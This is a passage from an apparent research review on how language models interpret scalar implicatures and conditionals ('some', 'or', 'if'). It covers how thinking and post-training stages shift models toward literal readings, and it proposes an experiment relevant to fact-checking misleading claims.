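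Still, knowledge and pragmatics are hard to separate completely. Quelhas and Johnson-Laird think what people know changes how they understand the word "or". Khemlani (2017) gives their example "Rui is playing tennis or he is surfing" in *The interpretation of disjunctions depends on the contents of its clauses*. The sentence seems to rule out Rui doing both, because nobody can do both at once. Knowledge also affects conditional perfection, the step from "if" to "only if". *Processing Attenuating NPIs in Indicative and Counterfactual Conditionals* discusses the sentence "If you drink coffee, your heart rate may go up". Readers don't conclude that their heart rate will stay the same without coffee, because they know many other things raise it. A model that ignored sentence content could easily make mistakes with this kind of inference too.

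### How models read "if"

Morosi and colleagues gave their sentences about the lawn and the pizza to models as well as people, in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. The models, tested in October and November 2025, included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Half the conditionals were promises and similar sentences, like Mary's promise to Paul. The others were what linguists call biscuit conditionals, like the one about pizza, where the second half doesn't depend on the first.

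In the critical items, the first half of the conditional was false, and the expected answers were that Paul didn't get the money but there was pizza. In the control items, the first half was true and the context also settled the second half. Models did about as well as people on the control items but much worse on the critical ones. The language made almost no difference.

Morosi and colleagues conclude that models fall back on the literal reading when it competes with the pragmatic one. That describes only about half of them. Twelve models, including the three named above, treated "if" as the material conditional, which leaves open whether Paul got paid. Another eight, including Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K2, read every "if" as "if and only if". They correctly concluded that Paul got nothing, but also tended to conclude that there was no pizza. The remaining five were inconsistent, had a bias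 towards "yes" or got everything wrong. Each model answered 36 critical items of each type, and three examples show how much they differed:

| | Promises and similar, correct | Biscuit conditionals, correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | over 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Falcon 7B | 2 of 36 | 17 of 36 |

Gemini most likely missed nearly all of the promises and biscuit conditionals by answering that there was no way to tell. Always answering "no" would have given it a perfect score on the promises, and always answering "yes" would have done the same on the biscuit conditionals. Morosi and colleagues coded people's answers as true, false or undetermined, but the models' answers only as true or false, so "no way to tell" presumably counted as a mistake.

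This answer is reasonable, because the question was "Based on what Mary says, is it true that Paul got 50€?", and what Mary strictly says doesn't settle it. Morosi and colleagues didn't ask the models to predict what other people would conclude, which is the ability a fact-checker needs. GPT-5 might decline to infer that Paul got nothing and still predict correctly that most people would infer it. The models that read every "if" as "if and only if" might do worse at such predictions, for example with the coffee sentence.

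Models can be less literal when asked a different question. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) tested how acceptable models find conditionals such as "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working". The TV probably will work, but the sentence sounds odd because socks have nothing to do with it. The models' judgements depended both on how probable the second half was given the first and on whether the two halves were connected, which has no bearing on a truth table. The size of the effect varied widely with the model and the prompt.

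Conditional perfection may not be an implicature at all. If listeners work it out from the literal meaning, it should take extra effort, but *Semantics Processing of Conditional Connectives* reports that Noveck and colleagues argue the evidence doesn't fit this. Evcen and Barner argue in *Already Perfect* that people start with the "only if" meaning and switch to the literal one when the context requires it. If they are right, a model's failure to make this inference suggests that it misunderstands the ordinary meaning of "if", and may not tell us much about whether it understands "some".

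Apart from the comparison of the two Llama models, neither study can identify what makes models too literal, because the models differ in size, data and many stages of training. GPT-4o was rigid in both studies, while versions of Llama and Mistral did best on RULEBREAKERS and read "if" as "if and only if" in the other test. This pattern may reflect how particular developers train their models, but the sample is small. Nobody seems to have published RULEBREAKERS scores for models from 2026. Newer models can still be too literal, though. Kou and colleagues found that thinking made most of the open reasoning models they tested read "some" or "or" more literally.

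## What thinking does to "some" and "or"

Varying how much a model thinks is a cleaner experiment than comparing different models, because the weights and the question stay the same. Kou and colleagues did this with 40 open models and seven closed ones.

Two theories about human listeners lead to opposite predictions about whether thinking makes a model draw more implicatures. The first is that drawing an implicature, such as inferring "not all" from "some", takes effort. Adults who reject "some elephants are mammals" respond more slowly than those who accept it, and adults reject it less often under time pressure, though other experiments suggest that the inference is not slow. If thinking gives a model the resources for this effort, the model should draw more implicatures. The rival theory is that "not all" comes to mind by default, and that listeners drop it when the context or a check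 of the literal meaning counts against it. A model that uses its thinking to check literal meanings would then draw fewer implicatures.

### The question and the measure

In a typical item, a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and the model has to answer whether it would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all teenagers criticize Guy". "Yes" is the pragmatic reading and "no" is the literal one. The items for "some" and "or" come from the test set by Jeretič and colleagues.

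Each model answered every item three times. Its score is the share of valid answers to each item that were pragmatic, averaged over the items. A model that answered one item pragmatically all three times and another only once would score 67% on the two. The effect of thinking is the score with thinking minus the score without it. Models could think for up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words). For models whose thinking can't be turned off, Kou and colleagues inserted an empty block in place of the thinking. For the GPT models, they compared the highest level of effort with the lowest.

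The table gives the change in percentage points. "Word scales" are pairs such as "good" and "excellent", where the weaker word suggests that the stronger one doesn't apply. The last column shows accuracy on indirect answers to yes-or-no questions.

| Model | "some" | "or" | Word scales | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +5.5 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +4.0 | +2.5 |
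| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50.0 | −57.6 | −32.9 | +26.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 | −0.3 | +3.2 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +7.5 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.5 | −20.0 | +15.0 | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | +41.7 | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | +20.8 | +2.5 |

In 30 of the 40 open models, thinking significantly reduced the pragmatic reading of "some", "or" or both. It had the opposite effect in four models and no significant effect in five, and it made one more literal only in the yes-or-no format. Kou and colleagues didn't correct this count for the number of tests, but chance would produce only about two such results among 40 models. The main test has only 26 to 33 items per word, so the figures for individual models are rough. On a larger set of 300 items per word, thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 37.7 points for both words.

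### Is it just a preference for "no"?

In the example about Guy, a model that became more reluctant to say "yes" would look more literal. Kou and colleagues checked for this by rewording the question to ask whether the second statement is "still left open", so that "no" became the pragmatic answer. Qwen3.5-9B still became more literal, by 31.7 points. But Qwen3-8B's pragmatic score on the reworded question rose by 22.7 points from almost zero, so part of its drop on the original question probably reflects a growing preference for "no". When Kou and colleagues removed the speaker's sentence, more effort made GPT-5 say "yes" more often, so reluctance to say "yes" can't explain why it became more literal.

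They also tried a version in which the model, instead of answering "yes" or "no", decides whether the second sentence must be true, may be true or false, or must be false. Thinking made 21 of 24 models more literal on at least one of the words. However, the first option reads "the second sentence must be true if the first is true", which is close to a definition of entailment. The literal answer is therefore correct in this version, and a model that gets better at logic should choose it more often.

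Some of the items are odd as well. In one, the speaker says "All teenagers criticize Guy", and the model is asked whether the speaker believes that "Some teenagers criticize Guy" is false. The test set's pragmatic label is "yes". In a trace that Kou and colleagues print, the model reasons that if all of them do then some of them do, and answers "no". I suspect most people would also answer "no", because they would find "some" a poor description but wouldn't think the speaker considers it false. Becoming more literal on items like this may be an improvement.

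Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average. Thinking lowered Qwen3.8-27B's pragmatic reading of "some" by 59.7 points when both sentences were negative, but raised it by 56.2 points when only the first sentence was negative, as in the step from "not all" to "some". Overall, there is good evidence that thinking makes most of these models more literal about "some" and "or", but the size of the effect depends heavily on the question.

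### Cutting the trace short

To find out when the reading changes, Kou and colleagues let a model finish its trace, then cut the trace after the first 32, 64 or more tokens and made the model answer from the shortened version. With no trace, Qwen3-8B read "some" pragmatically 35.8% of the time. This rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens and fell to 1.1% by the end of the trace. "Or" showed the same pattern. Kou and colleagues call this "entertain, then cancel" and propose a remedy based on it, which is to use the model's early answer.

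Not every model showed the early rise. Qwen3-32B's score was already 17.2 points lower after 128 tokens, and 56.7 points lower at the end. Phi-4-reasoning's score also fell without rising first, from 61.5% to 9.0%.

Limiting how long Qwen3-8B could think gave a similar result. Compared with no thinking, a limit of 128 tokens raised the pragmatic reading of "some" by 37.2 points and a limit of 512 raised it by 5.1, but a limit of 1,024 lowered it by 21.8, making the model more literal. In tests of whether models can infer what people believe and want, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) similarly found that reasoning models did no better than others overall, and that limiting the length of their reasoning reduced their failures.

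Kou and colleagues also report that 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces for "some" gave a pragmatic answer at an early cut and a literal answer at the end. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they tried up to eight cuts per trace. If each forced answer had an independent 13% chance of being pragmatic, eight cuts would produce at least one pragmatic answer in about 67% of traces. The average curve is more convincing, but an answer forced from half a trace shows only what that text leads to, and Kou and colleagues don't treat it as a view of what is happening inside the model.

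The reason for the late change is also unclear. It was predicted to follow words such as "technically", but these words came before it in only 20.6% of the Qwen3-8B traces that changed, and were just as common in traces that didn't change.

### What the model thinks about

If models read "some" literally after long thinking because they use that thinking to check entailment, making them think about something else should change how they read it. Kou and colleagues tested this by starting the model's thinking with a fixed sentence about what the speaker intends to convey. For comparison, they used sentences of the same length about reasoning carefully or about what the words strictly entail. With the sentence about intent, Qwen3-32B read "some" pragmatically 29.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% when it thought normally and about 10% with either of the other sentences. Qwen3.5-9B went from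 1.3% to 44.9%, slightly above its score without thinking. The sentence had less effect on Qwen3-8B, which scored 12.8% with it and 9.0% with the one about entailment, a difference well within the noise.

*PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to think this way. The model writes its own short scenarios and questions about implied meaning, and discards the ones it judges poor. It then answers the rest under an instruction to compare what the speaker said with what they would have said if they had meant something else. This is Grice's reasoning about "some" and "all". Next, the model learns to imitate those answers without seeing the instruction. Finally, it trains by reinforcement learning, with its own judgement of correctness as the reward.

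Training that included a comparison of alternatives raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on three tests of implied meaning by an average of 5.4 points, without much harm to mathematics. Part of the gain came from practice. On one of the tests, the model scored 73.4% before training, 77.5% after the same training without the comparison, and 80.5% with it. Kou and colleagues ran the trained model on their own items and found that it read "some" pragmatically 19.2% of the time when thinking. The original model did so 0.0% of the time with thinking and 29.5% without. Training therefore restored about two thirds of the pragmatic readings lost to thinking, which suggests that long reasoning doesn't have to be literal.

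### What improves with thinking

Thinking helps with most inferences that depend on context. In one item from a set of indirect answers, X asks "Do you want a new challenge?" and Y, who is considering a change of job, answers that work has been boring. With thinking, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 17.5 points on this set and from 78.5% to 89.3% on a set of figurative sentences. The table's gain on indirect answers comes from a different, smaller set, and for Qwen3-8B it could be due to chance.

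The model also got better at presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted. "The minister has stopped taking bribes" presupposes that the minister used to take them. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 49.5% to 71.8% on constructed examples and by 9.9 points on examples from real texts. Kou and colleagues tested 14 models on the presuppositions from real texts and on the larger set of indirect answers, and none got significantly worse at either.

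A likely explanation is that these items have no easy literal answer. "I've been so bored at work" doesn't mention wanting a challenge, so a model has to reason about the speaker to answer at all. With "some", the model can stop at the dictionary meaning. Word scales fit this explanation less well, because a model could also stop at the literal meaning of "good". Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's share of pragmatic answers on word scales, but only from 4.9% to 10.4%, so the model still usually missed the implicature.

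The evidence about presuppositions is also mixed. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 120 people on presuppositions inside "if" sentences. The models that reasoned better gave less human-like ratings, and the models closest to people often lacked a coherent explanation. Because the study compared different models, it doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

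DeepSeek-V4 is the most interesting exception on "some". Switching thinking on raised the pragmatic reading by 8.9 points in the Pro version and 16.9 in the smaller Flash version, but Kou and colleagues tested both only in the yes-or-no format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also became more pragmatic in that format, yet it became more literal in the three-way format, by 5.1 points for "some" and 15.6 for "or". When Kou and colleagues reworded the yes-or-no question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer, Sonnet's pragmatic score fell by 13 points. Much of its apparent gain was therefore a growing tendency to say "yes", and the same may be true of DeepSeek-V4's gain. Claude Opus 4.8 became slightly more pragmatic with both wordings, which looks more genuine, but it barely changed in the three-way format.

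### ImplicatureX

A speaker can withdraw an implicature, so a good listener has to know when to drop it. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, built a test of this called ImplicatureX. In one item, a speaker in a recorded phone conversation says that some places "really nail them for tax", which suggests that not all places do. The speaker then withdraws that suggestion by adding "I think they all do that now".

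Of the 271 items, 46 use "some", 31 come from newspaper articles, 144 from short invented dialogues and 50 from real phone conversations. Two linguists checked the items, and 90 people rated how likely each implied meaning was, with or without an added sentence withdrawing it. The models had to label the implied meaning true or false. A model counts as recognising an implied meaning if it gives "true" a higher probability than "false", and as detecting a withdrawal if the added sentence lowers the probability of "true".

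The table shows the percentages for the items with "some". Qwen3 could think for up to 512 tokens, and the GPT models used medium effort.

| Model | Recognised, no thinking | Recognised, thinking | Withdrawal noticed, no thinking | Withdrawal noticed, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 80.4 | 82.6 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.1 | 58.7 | 67.4 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.7 | 93.5 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
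| GPT-5.2 | 80.4 | 67.4 | 89.1 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.1 | 82.6 | 87.0 | 93.5 |

All five models recognised fewer implicatures with thinking, and four of them noticed more withdrawals. Some of the drops in recognition are tiny: one item for Qwen3-32B and three for GPT-5.4. When Kou and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-8B without the 512-token limit, recognition fell much further, to 65.2%.

The perfect score without thinking may not reflect much understanding. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues asked the models about the implied meanings without showing them what the speaker had said, Qwen3-8B still preferred "true" for 97.8% of the items with "some". It seems to have a strong tendency to accept "some, but not all", whatever the conversation. Thinking weakens this tendency, so the model loses correct answers that may not have depended on what the speaker said.

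The results for the dialogues were again different. On the invented ones, thinking raised GPT-5.2's recognition of implicatures from 67.4% to 74.3% and GPT-5.4's from 76.4% to 80.6%. It didn't help either model with the real phone conversations, where they recognised at most half of the implicatures and people recognised 78%. The improvement on indirect answers may therefore depend on the tidy exchanges in test sets.

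### Is the literal answer a mistake?

"Some teenagers criticize Guy" is literally true if all of them do, and Kou and colleagues accept both this reading and "some but not all" as legitimate. The literal answer is also excusable because the question doesn't establish that the speaker knows about all the teenagers.

People don't always give the pragmatic answer either. In *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate* (Jasbi, Waldon and Degen, 2019), 200 people saw cards with animals on them, along with guesses by a blindfolded character called Bob. When a card showed a cat and a dog and Bob had guessed "a cat or a dog", 38% of the judgements were "wrong" if the only choices were "wrong" and "right". With "neither" as a third choice, 23% were "wrong" and 11% were "neither". Bob was only guessing, which weakens the suggestion of "not both". But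 in the first experiment of *The Cost of the Epistemic Step*, only about a quarter of participants rejected "some" as inappropriate even when the speaker had full information.

People can accept such a sentence without being satisfied with it. In *Pragmatic tolerance*, some adults who could answer in their own words commented on an underinformative sentence instead of rejecting it outright. A choice between "yes" and "no" would have hidden this.

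The strength of the implicature also depends heavily on the surrounding words, as Degen found in *Investigating the distribution of some (but not all) implicatures* by asking people about real uses of "some" from a collection of 1,363 utterances. Breheny, Sun and Tian, in *Rates of scalar inferences beyond 'some'*, summarise the result as the "not all" reading being unavailable around half the time. The items with "some" in ImplicatureX come from the same collection, yet people's recognition score is 100%. The scoring probably explains much of this difference. An item counts as recognised if people rate the implied meaning above their own average rating, and the speaker had withdrawn that meaning in half of the items they rated.

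A model that always infers "not all" from "some" would therefore be a poor guide to what people infer, and so would one that infers it 1.1% of the time. A fact-checker needs a model that can tell when people would make the inference. Kou and colleagues tested one part of this ability with scenarios in which the speaker either had or hadn't checked every object. A panel of annotators judged "some" misleading in all the scenarios where the speaker had checked every object and acceptable in all the others. Most models hardly distinguished the two kinds of scenario. With thinking, Qwen3-32B's pragmatic score was only 4.2 points higher when the speaker had checked every object. The gap was 84.0 points for gpt-oss-120b at low effort, but only 62.5 at high effort. Failing to distinguish these scenarios is a clearer fault than choosing the literal reading of a sentence without context, because here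 the context supports one reading over the other.

Like Morosi and colleagues, Kou and colleagues asked the models what they themselves would conclude, not what other people would.

### Which misleading claims are affected

Thinking probably makes it harder for a model to catch misleading claims like the engineer's report that some tests failed. A model that no longer infers "not all" from "some" has no false conclusion to compare with the test log. The same is true when a company that has decided to close two offices announces that it will close one or the other. Here the misleading inference is "not both", which is what Kou and colleagues tested for "or".

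Their results are less relevant to the tariff example, because a model could stop inferring "not both" and still infer that other countries may face the rise. The closest evidence on calling an event "possible" when it is certain comes from the items with modal words, where the results are mixed. Thinking lowered the rate of pragmatic readings by 12.5 points in both Qwen3-8B and GPT-5 but raised it by 29.7 points in OLMo-3-32B-Think.

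Thinking should make evasive answers easier to catch. For example, a politician who is asked whether they repaid a loan and replies "I have always met my obligations" implies a "yes" that may be false. Thinking should also prevent some false alarms, since a speaker who says "some of the tests failed, in fact all of them did" hasn't misled anyone.

Thinking also helps models handle loaded questions, but only modestly. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned about 13,000 claims into questions and requests, from neutral enquiries to demands for an article supporting the claim. With thinking, Qwen3-8B handled 67.2% of the false claims correctly, up from 54.7%. But its accuracy on true claims fell from 76.8% to 69.8%, so it had partly become more inclined to disagree. GPT-5 Mini improved from 63.3% to 68.3% on false claims,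 with almost no loss on true ones. Even with thinking, the models failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims.

These claims were false, so catching them is a different task from noticing that a true claim misleads. The closest data come from a small group of health claims that experts had rated as mixed, for which the right response was neither to agree nor to disagree. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this 18.5% of the time without thinking and 5.0% with it, and gpt-oss-20b fell from 25.7% to 7.4% at low effort. Qwen3 improved by about two points from a very low start. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that thinking generally made models more decisive. That is a disadvantage when a claim is partly right, because the model has to accept what is true and still object to the misleading impression.

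## How the default reading changes during post-training

Thinking can change how a model reads "some" without changing its weights, but logic training does change them. A closer test of Chan and colleagues' argument is therefore to compare one model's default readings at successive stages of training. Kou and colleagues did this with several open models whose developers had published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

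Comparisons of successive commercial models give much weaker evidence. *Gricean Maxims in LLM Development*, a short preliminary test, found that newer closed models switched between pragmatic and literal readings less than GPT-3.5 did. But the largest difference was about three percentage points, and the models differed in far more than one stage of training.

### One model at several stages

A base model, which has had only pretraining, continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions, so Kou and colleagues put the same four worked examples before every question. They didn't let the models write any reasoning. Of the two possible answers, they counted the one a model gave the higher probability as its reading.

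The last column of the table gives accuracy on indirect answers, and the other columns give the percentage of pragmatic readings. "RL" here means reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check.

| Checkpoint | "some" | "or" | Word scales | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, base | 75.6 | 74.7 | 39.5 | 67.0 |
| then SFT on thinking traces | 39.7 | 50.5 | 5.3 | 76.8 |
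| then DPO | 53.8 | 48.5 | 4.6 | 75.1 |
| then RL | 32.1 | 42.4 | 4.4 | 74.7 |
| OLMo-3 7B, base, then only RL on mathematics | 78.2 | 77.8 | 38.9 | 67.7 |
| OLMo-3 7B, base, then only RL on mixed tasks | 94.9 | 82.8 | 51.4 | 68.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, base | 43.6 | 31.3 | 19.6 | 69.8 |
| then SFT | 42.3 | 31.3 | 32.9 | 73.3 |
| then DPO | 37.2 | 19.2 | 32.9 | 70.5 |
| then RL | 24.4 | 16.2 | 34.4 | 70.5 |
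| Tülu-3 8B, after SFT | 46.2 | 5.1 | 10.2 | 76.5 |
| then DPO | 14.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 73.7 |
| then RL | 14.1 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 41.0 | 7.1 | 32.9 | 66.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (RL from the base) | 41.0 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 66.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (SFT on thinking traces) | 85.9 | 65.7 | 46.8 | 73.7 |

All three families with several stages became more literal about "some", but at different points. OLMo-3 changed most when it learned to imitate long written reasoning. DPO then brought back some of the pragmatic readings, and RL removed them again. In Tülu-3, the whole drop in pragmatic readings came with DPO. In OLMo-2, the largest drop came with RL for "some" and with DPO for "or".

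Kou and colleagues predicted before their main runs that RL would cause the change, and said that a change at the SFT stage would count against the prediction. OLMo-3 changed at the SFT stage, and they record the result as mixed.

The effect of post-training seems to depend on the starting model as well as the recipe. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo-2's developers used the instruction and preference data from Tülu-3. Yet DPO lowered the pragmatic reading of "some" by 32 points in Tülu-3 and by only 5 in OLMo-2.

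### Do checkable rewards make a model literal?

Rewarding a model for answers that a program can check doesn't by itself make it read "some" literally. OLMo-3's base model kept its pragmatic readings after RL on mathematics, and became more pragmatic after RL on instruction following (89.7%) or mixed tasks. Two RL projects that started from Qwen2.5's base model also barely changed how it reads "some". These results count against any simple version of the argument that formal training suppresses implicature, because mathematics is among the most formal kinds of training data.

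But RL did weaken pragmatic readings in some models. In the OLMo-3 model that had already been trained to think and gone through DPO, the rate of pragmatic readings of "some" fell from 53.8% to 47.4% after 100 steps, 41.0% after 500 and 32.1% at the end. Open-Reasoner-Zero kept its reading of "some" but lost most of its implicatures on word scales, such as the inference from "good" to "not excellent", so a developer who tested only "some" would have missed the change.

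OLMo-3's decline may have happened because the literal answers it reached by thinking gradually became its default answers too. After DPO, thinking lowered its pragmatic readings of "some" by 32.1 points, but after the last RL step the drop was only 2.6 points, because the default had become more literal. So a model can look safe in a test that switches thinking on and off even though it is literal either way.

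Learning from thinking traces doesn't always have this effect. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B also learned from a reasoning model's traces, but it interpreted "some" pragmatically more than twice as often as its base model. Kou and colleagues give this comparison less weight because the two models differ in more than one stage of training.

### How much the checkpoints can show

The test has only 26 to 33 items for each word. OLMo-2's drop on "some" at the RL stage is three or four items, so it could easily be noise. The drops in OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 are about three times as large, so they are less likely to be noise.

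A changing preference for "yes" or "no" could also explain part of the pattern. "Yes" is the pragmatic answer in these questions, and OLMo-3's scores for "some", "or" and word scales fell together at the SFT stage. The same three scores rose together in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and after RL on mixed tasks. Kou and colleagues checked for this bias when they studied thinking, by rewording the question for several models, but they don't report the same check for the checkpoints. A model that normally thinks first may also behave oddly when it has to answer immediately.

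Each stage changes the data, the training method and the style of the answers at once, so the comparison can't show which change mattered. It also doesn't isolate the effect of logic training, because these are general recipes for chatbots and reasoning models, and Kou and colleagues don't say how much formal logic the data contained.

The results still make one part of Chan and colleagues' argument more plausible. Post-training can apparently shift the default reading of "some" by 30 or 40 points unintentionally, and a developer who looks only at accuracy won't notice. But at the SFT stage, OLMo-3 became almost 10 points better at indirect answers even as it became much more literal about "some", so it didn't lose pragmatic ability in general.

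### Why other tests show improvement

Base models now pick up pragmatic skills in pretraining that earlier research suggested came from post-training. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested models on exchanges such as "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and "I have to work". Without examples in the prompt, no base model scored above 61%, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for people. Most models fine-tuned with a separate instruction for each example scored above 70%, while those fine-tuned with one instruction per dataset scored close to the base models. When Yu and colleagues later repeated the test, OLMo-2 32B scored 75.5% with pretraining alone.

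The researchers' own test requires an explanation instead of a yes or no. In one item, someone asks a colleague "Are you going to the gym?", and the colleague says either "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what the speaker intends by one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other. GPT-4o wrote the replies and the reference explanations, and three of the researchers kept the 650 items that all three approved. GPT-4.1 scored the models' explanations out of ten and chose the better of two.

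Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored around 6, and models after DPO generally scored 8 or more. In direct comparisons of Tülu-3 8B's explanations, GPT-4.1 preferred the SFT version's to the base model's 73.7% of the time, and the DPO version's to the SFT version's 68.0% of the time. The one exception to the general trend was OLMo-2 32B, whose base model beat its SFT version 56.7% of the time.

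So the same step, from SFT to DPO in Tülu-3 8B, improved the explanations and removed most of the "not all" inferences. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. Yu and colleagues tell the model that there is an intention to explain and show it the alternative reply. Kou and colleagues give it a sentence with "some" and leave it to determine whether the speaker means more than the literal meaning. A model could explain hints well when someone points them out and still not act on them by default.

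Some of the improvement may also come from clearer writing. DPO trains models to produce answers that people prefer, and a judge may favour a clear explanation over a clumsy one that shows the same understanding. Human ratings of a sample agreed fairly well with GPT-4.1's, but people can have this bias too. GPT-4.1 preferred OLMo-2 7B's explanations after DPO 80.2% of the time, yet the model was slightly less accurate on indirect answers than after SFT.

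Fact-checking requires a model both to notice what a claim implies and to explain it. Yu and colleagues measure something close to the second skill, so their results are encouraging for a system that explicitly asks a model what readers will take from a claim. They are less encouraging for a system that only asks whether a claim is supported and relies on the model to notice the implicature. The test also doesn't separate different kinds of implied meaning, so explanations of what "some" implies could have become worse while explanations of sarcasm improved.

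### A parallel in people

Studying mathematics seems to change how people read "if", even when nobody teaches them logic. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, tested 44 mathematics students and 38 literature students in England, aged about 16, at the start and end of a school year. The students reasoned about abstract rules, such as "if a card shows a T, it also shows a 7". The mathematics students became less likely to conclude "not 7" from "not T", which is conditional perfection. They moved mainly towards treating the rule as irrelevant when there is no T, rather than towards the material conditional, since they also drew fewer valid inferences from "not 7" to "not T". The literature students' answers didn't change significantly. The students had chosen their own subjects, so studying mathematics may not have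 caused the difference, and a change in how they reason about cards may not affect how they understand a promise. Courses in logic have had less consistent effects. Attridge, Aberdein and Inglis (2016), in *Does studying logic improve logical reasoning?*, found that a course improved conditional reasoning only in students who had studied logic before.

In *Insights into pragmatic strengthening from a new training paradigm*, Bade, Chung and colleagues (2024) report a closer parallel to rewarding literal answers. They gave people feedback that encouraged either literal or pragmatic readings of simple sentences with "or", then tested them on sentences such as "she liked the spinach and the eggs, or she liked the potatoes". The pragmatic reading is that she liked either the first two and not the potatoes, or the potatoes and neither of the others. The rule that "or" means "not both" doesn't produce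 this reading, because it would allow her to like the potatoes and the eggs. Both kinds of feedback still carried over to these sentences, so people had apparently learned a general habit of reading more or less into a sentence. If models generalise in the same way, rewarding literal readings of a few simple sentences could change how they read many others.

### The experiment that would settle it

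The missing experiment would take one model and give several copies of it different training:

| Copy | Further training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | To provide a starting point |
| Logic | Puzzles with valid and invalid inferences | To test the training in dispute |
| Control | As many exercises on another subject, with the same length and format | To measure the effect of any narrow training |
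| Pragmatics | Exercises on implied meaning | To check that the tests can detect an improvement |
| Mixed | Logic puzzles and ordinary conversation | To test a possible safeguard |

The experiment should start with a model that draws implicatures, such as "not all" from "some", often enough for a decline to be measurable. Tülu-3 after DPO would be a poor choice because it reads "some" pragmatically only 14.1% of the time. OLMo-3's base model would be better, but fact-checkers are more likely to use a finished chatbot, so the experiment should also include a chatbot that still draws these implicatures fairly often.

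The logic copy should come in two versions, one trained only on rules about words such as "if" and "not", and the other also taught that "all" entails "some" and that A entails "A or B". If only the second version becomes literal about "some" and "or", developers could avoid the harm by leaving out the two extra rules. If both versions also stop inferring "not excellent" from "good", the training has made them more literal in general. Morishita and colleagues' Additional Logic Training could supply most of the puzzles.

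*Understand the Implication* (2025) offers a suitable method for training the pragmatics copy. It uses either SFT or DPO to teach models to write out their reasoning about an indirect answer before interpreting it. Park and colleagues discourage their model from drifting far from its SFT version during RL. Researchers could put the same limit on the logic copy to test whether it prevents side effects.

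All the copies would then take four kinds of test:

1. Logic problems, to confirm that the logic training worked.
2. Implicature questions, with and without thinking, worded so that the pragmatic answer is "yes" in half of them and "no" in the other half. With 26 items, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 10 points. With 300 items, it is about 3.
3. Questions about what most readers would conclude from a sentence, with answers from real readers for comparison.
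4. Claims with evidence, which the model has to label as false, fair, or true but misleading.

The fourth test is the most important and would take the most work to build. Each claim should appear with two sets of evidence, so that a model can't succeed by flagging every sentence that contains "some". For example, "Some of the tests failed" is misleading if all ten tests in the log failed, and fair if four failed and six passed. To set the correct labels, researchers would ask people who haven't seen the evidence what they conclude from each claim, and check those conclusions against the evidence. The test should also include claims with "or" and "possibly", real claims from the news, and plain falsehoods, which logic training might help a model catch.

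Suppose the untrained copy catches 70% of the misleading claims, the control copy 65% and the logic copy 55%. Narrow training of any kind would account for about 5 of the 15 lost points, and the logic training for the other 10. Researchers should also count false alarms, because a copy that flags fewer claims of every kind may only have a higher threshold for flagging. They should repeat each training run several times, because results vary by chance.

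If the logic copy reads "some" literally but still predicts what readers will conclude and catches as many misleading claims as before, the change in its default reading is harmless for fact-checking. If it predicts readers' conclusions well when asked but misses the misleading claims, a better prompt may be enough to fix the problem. Chan and colleagues would have the strongest support if the copy lost both abilities and no prompt could restore them. Further training might not easily reverse such a loss. Kou and colleagues tried fine-tuning and preference tuning on a model's own correct traces to counter the effect of thinking, and neither method met the standards they had set in advance.

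A negative result from one model wouldn't prove that logic training is safe, because OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 responded so differently to their training. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several models and more than one kind of logic training.

Before running the full experiment, researchers could give the fourth test to the published checkpoints of OLMo-3 and Tülu-3, which are already known to differ in how they read "some". This would require no training. If Tülu-3 catches misleading uses of "some" as well after DPO as before it, a literal default reading is probably not much of a problem for fact-checkers. If it catches far fewer after DPO, the full experiment becomes much more urgent.

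## When human-like inference is the fault: over-reading and fallacies

A model can read too much into a statement as well as too little. Models also repeat some human reasoning mistakes. Over-reading and these mistakes are both reasons to train models in logic, since stricter reasoning should reduce them.

### When the literal meaning is the right one

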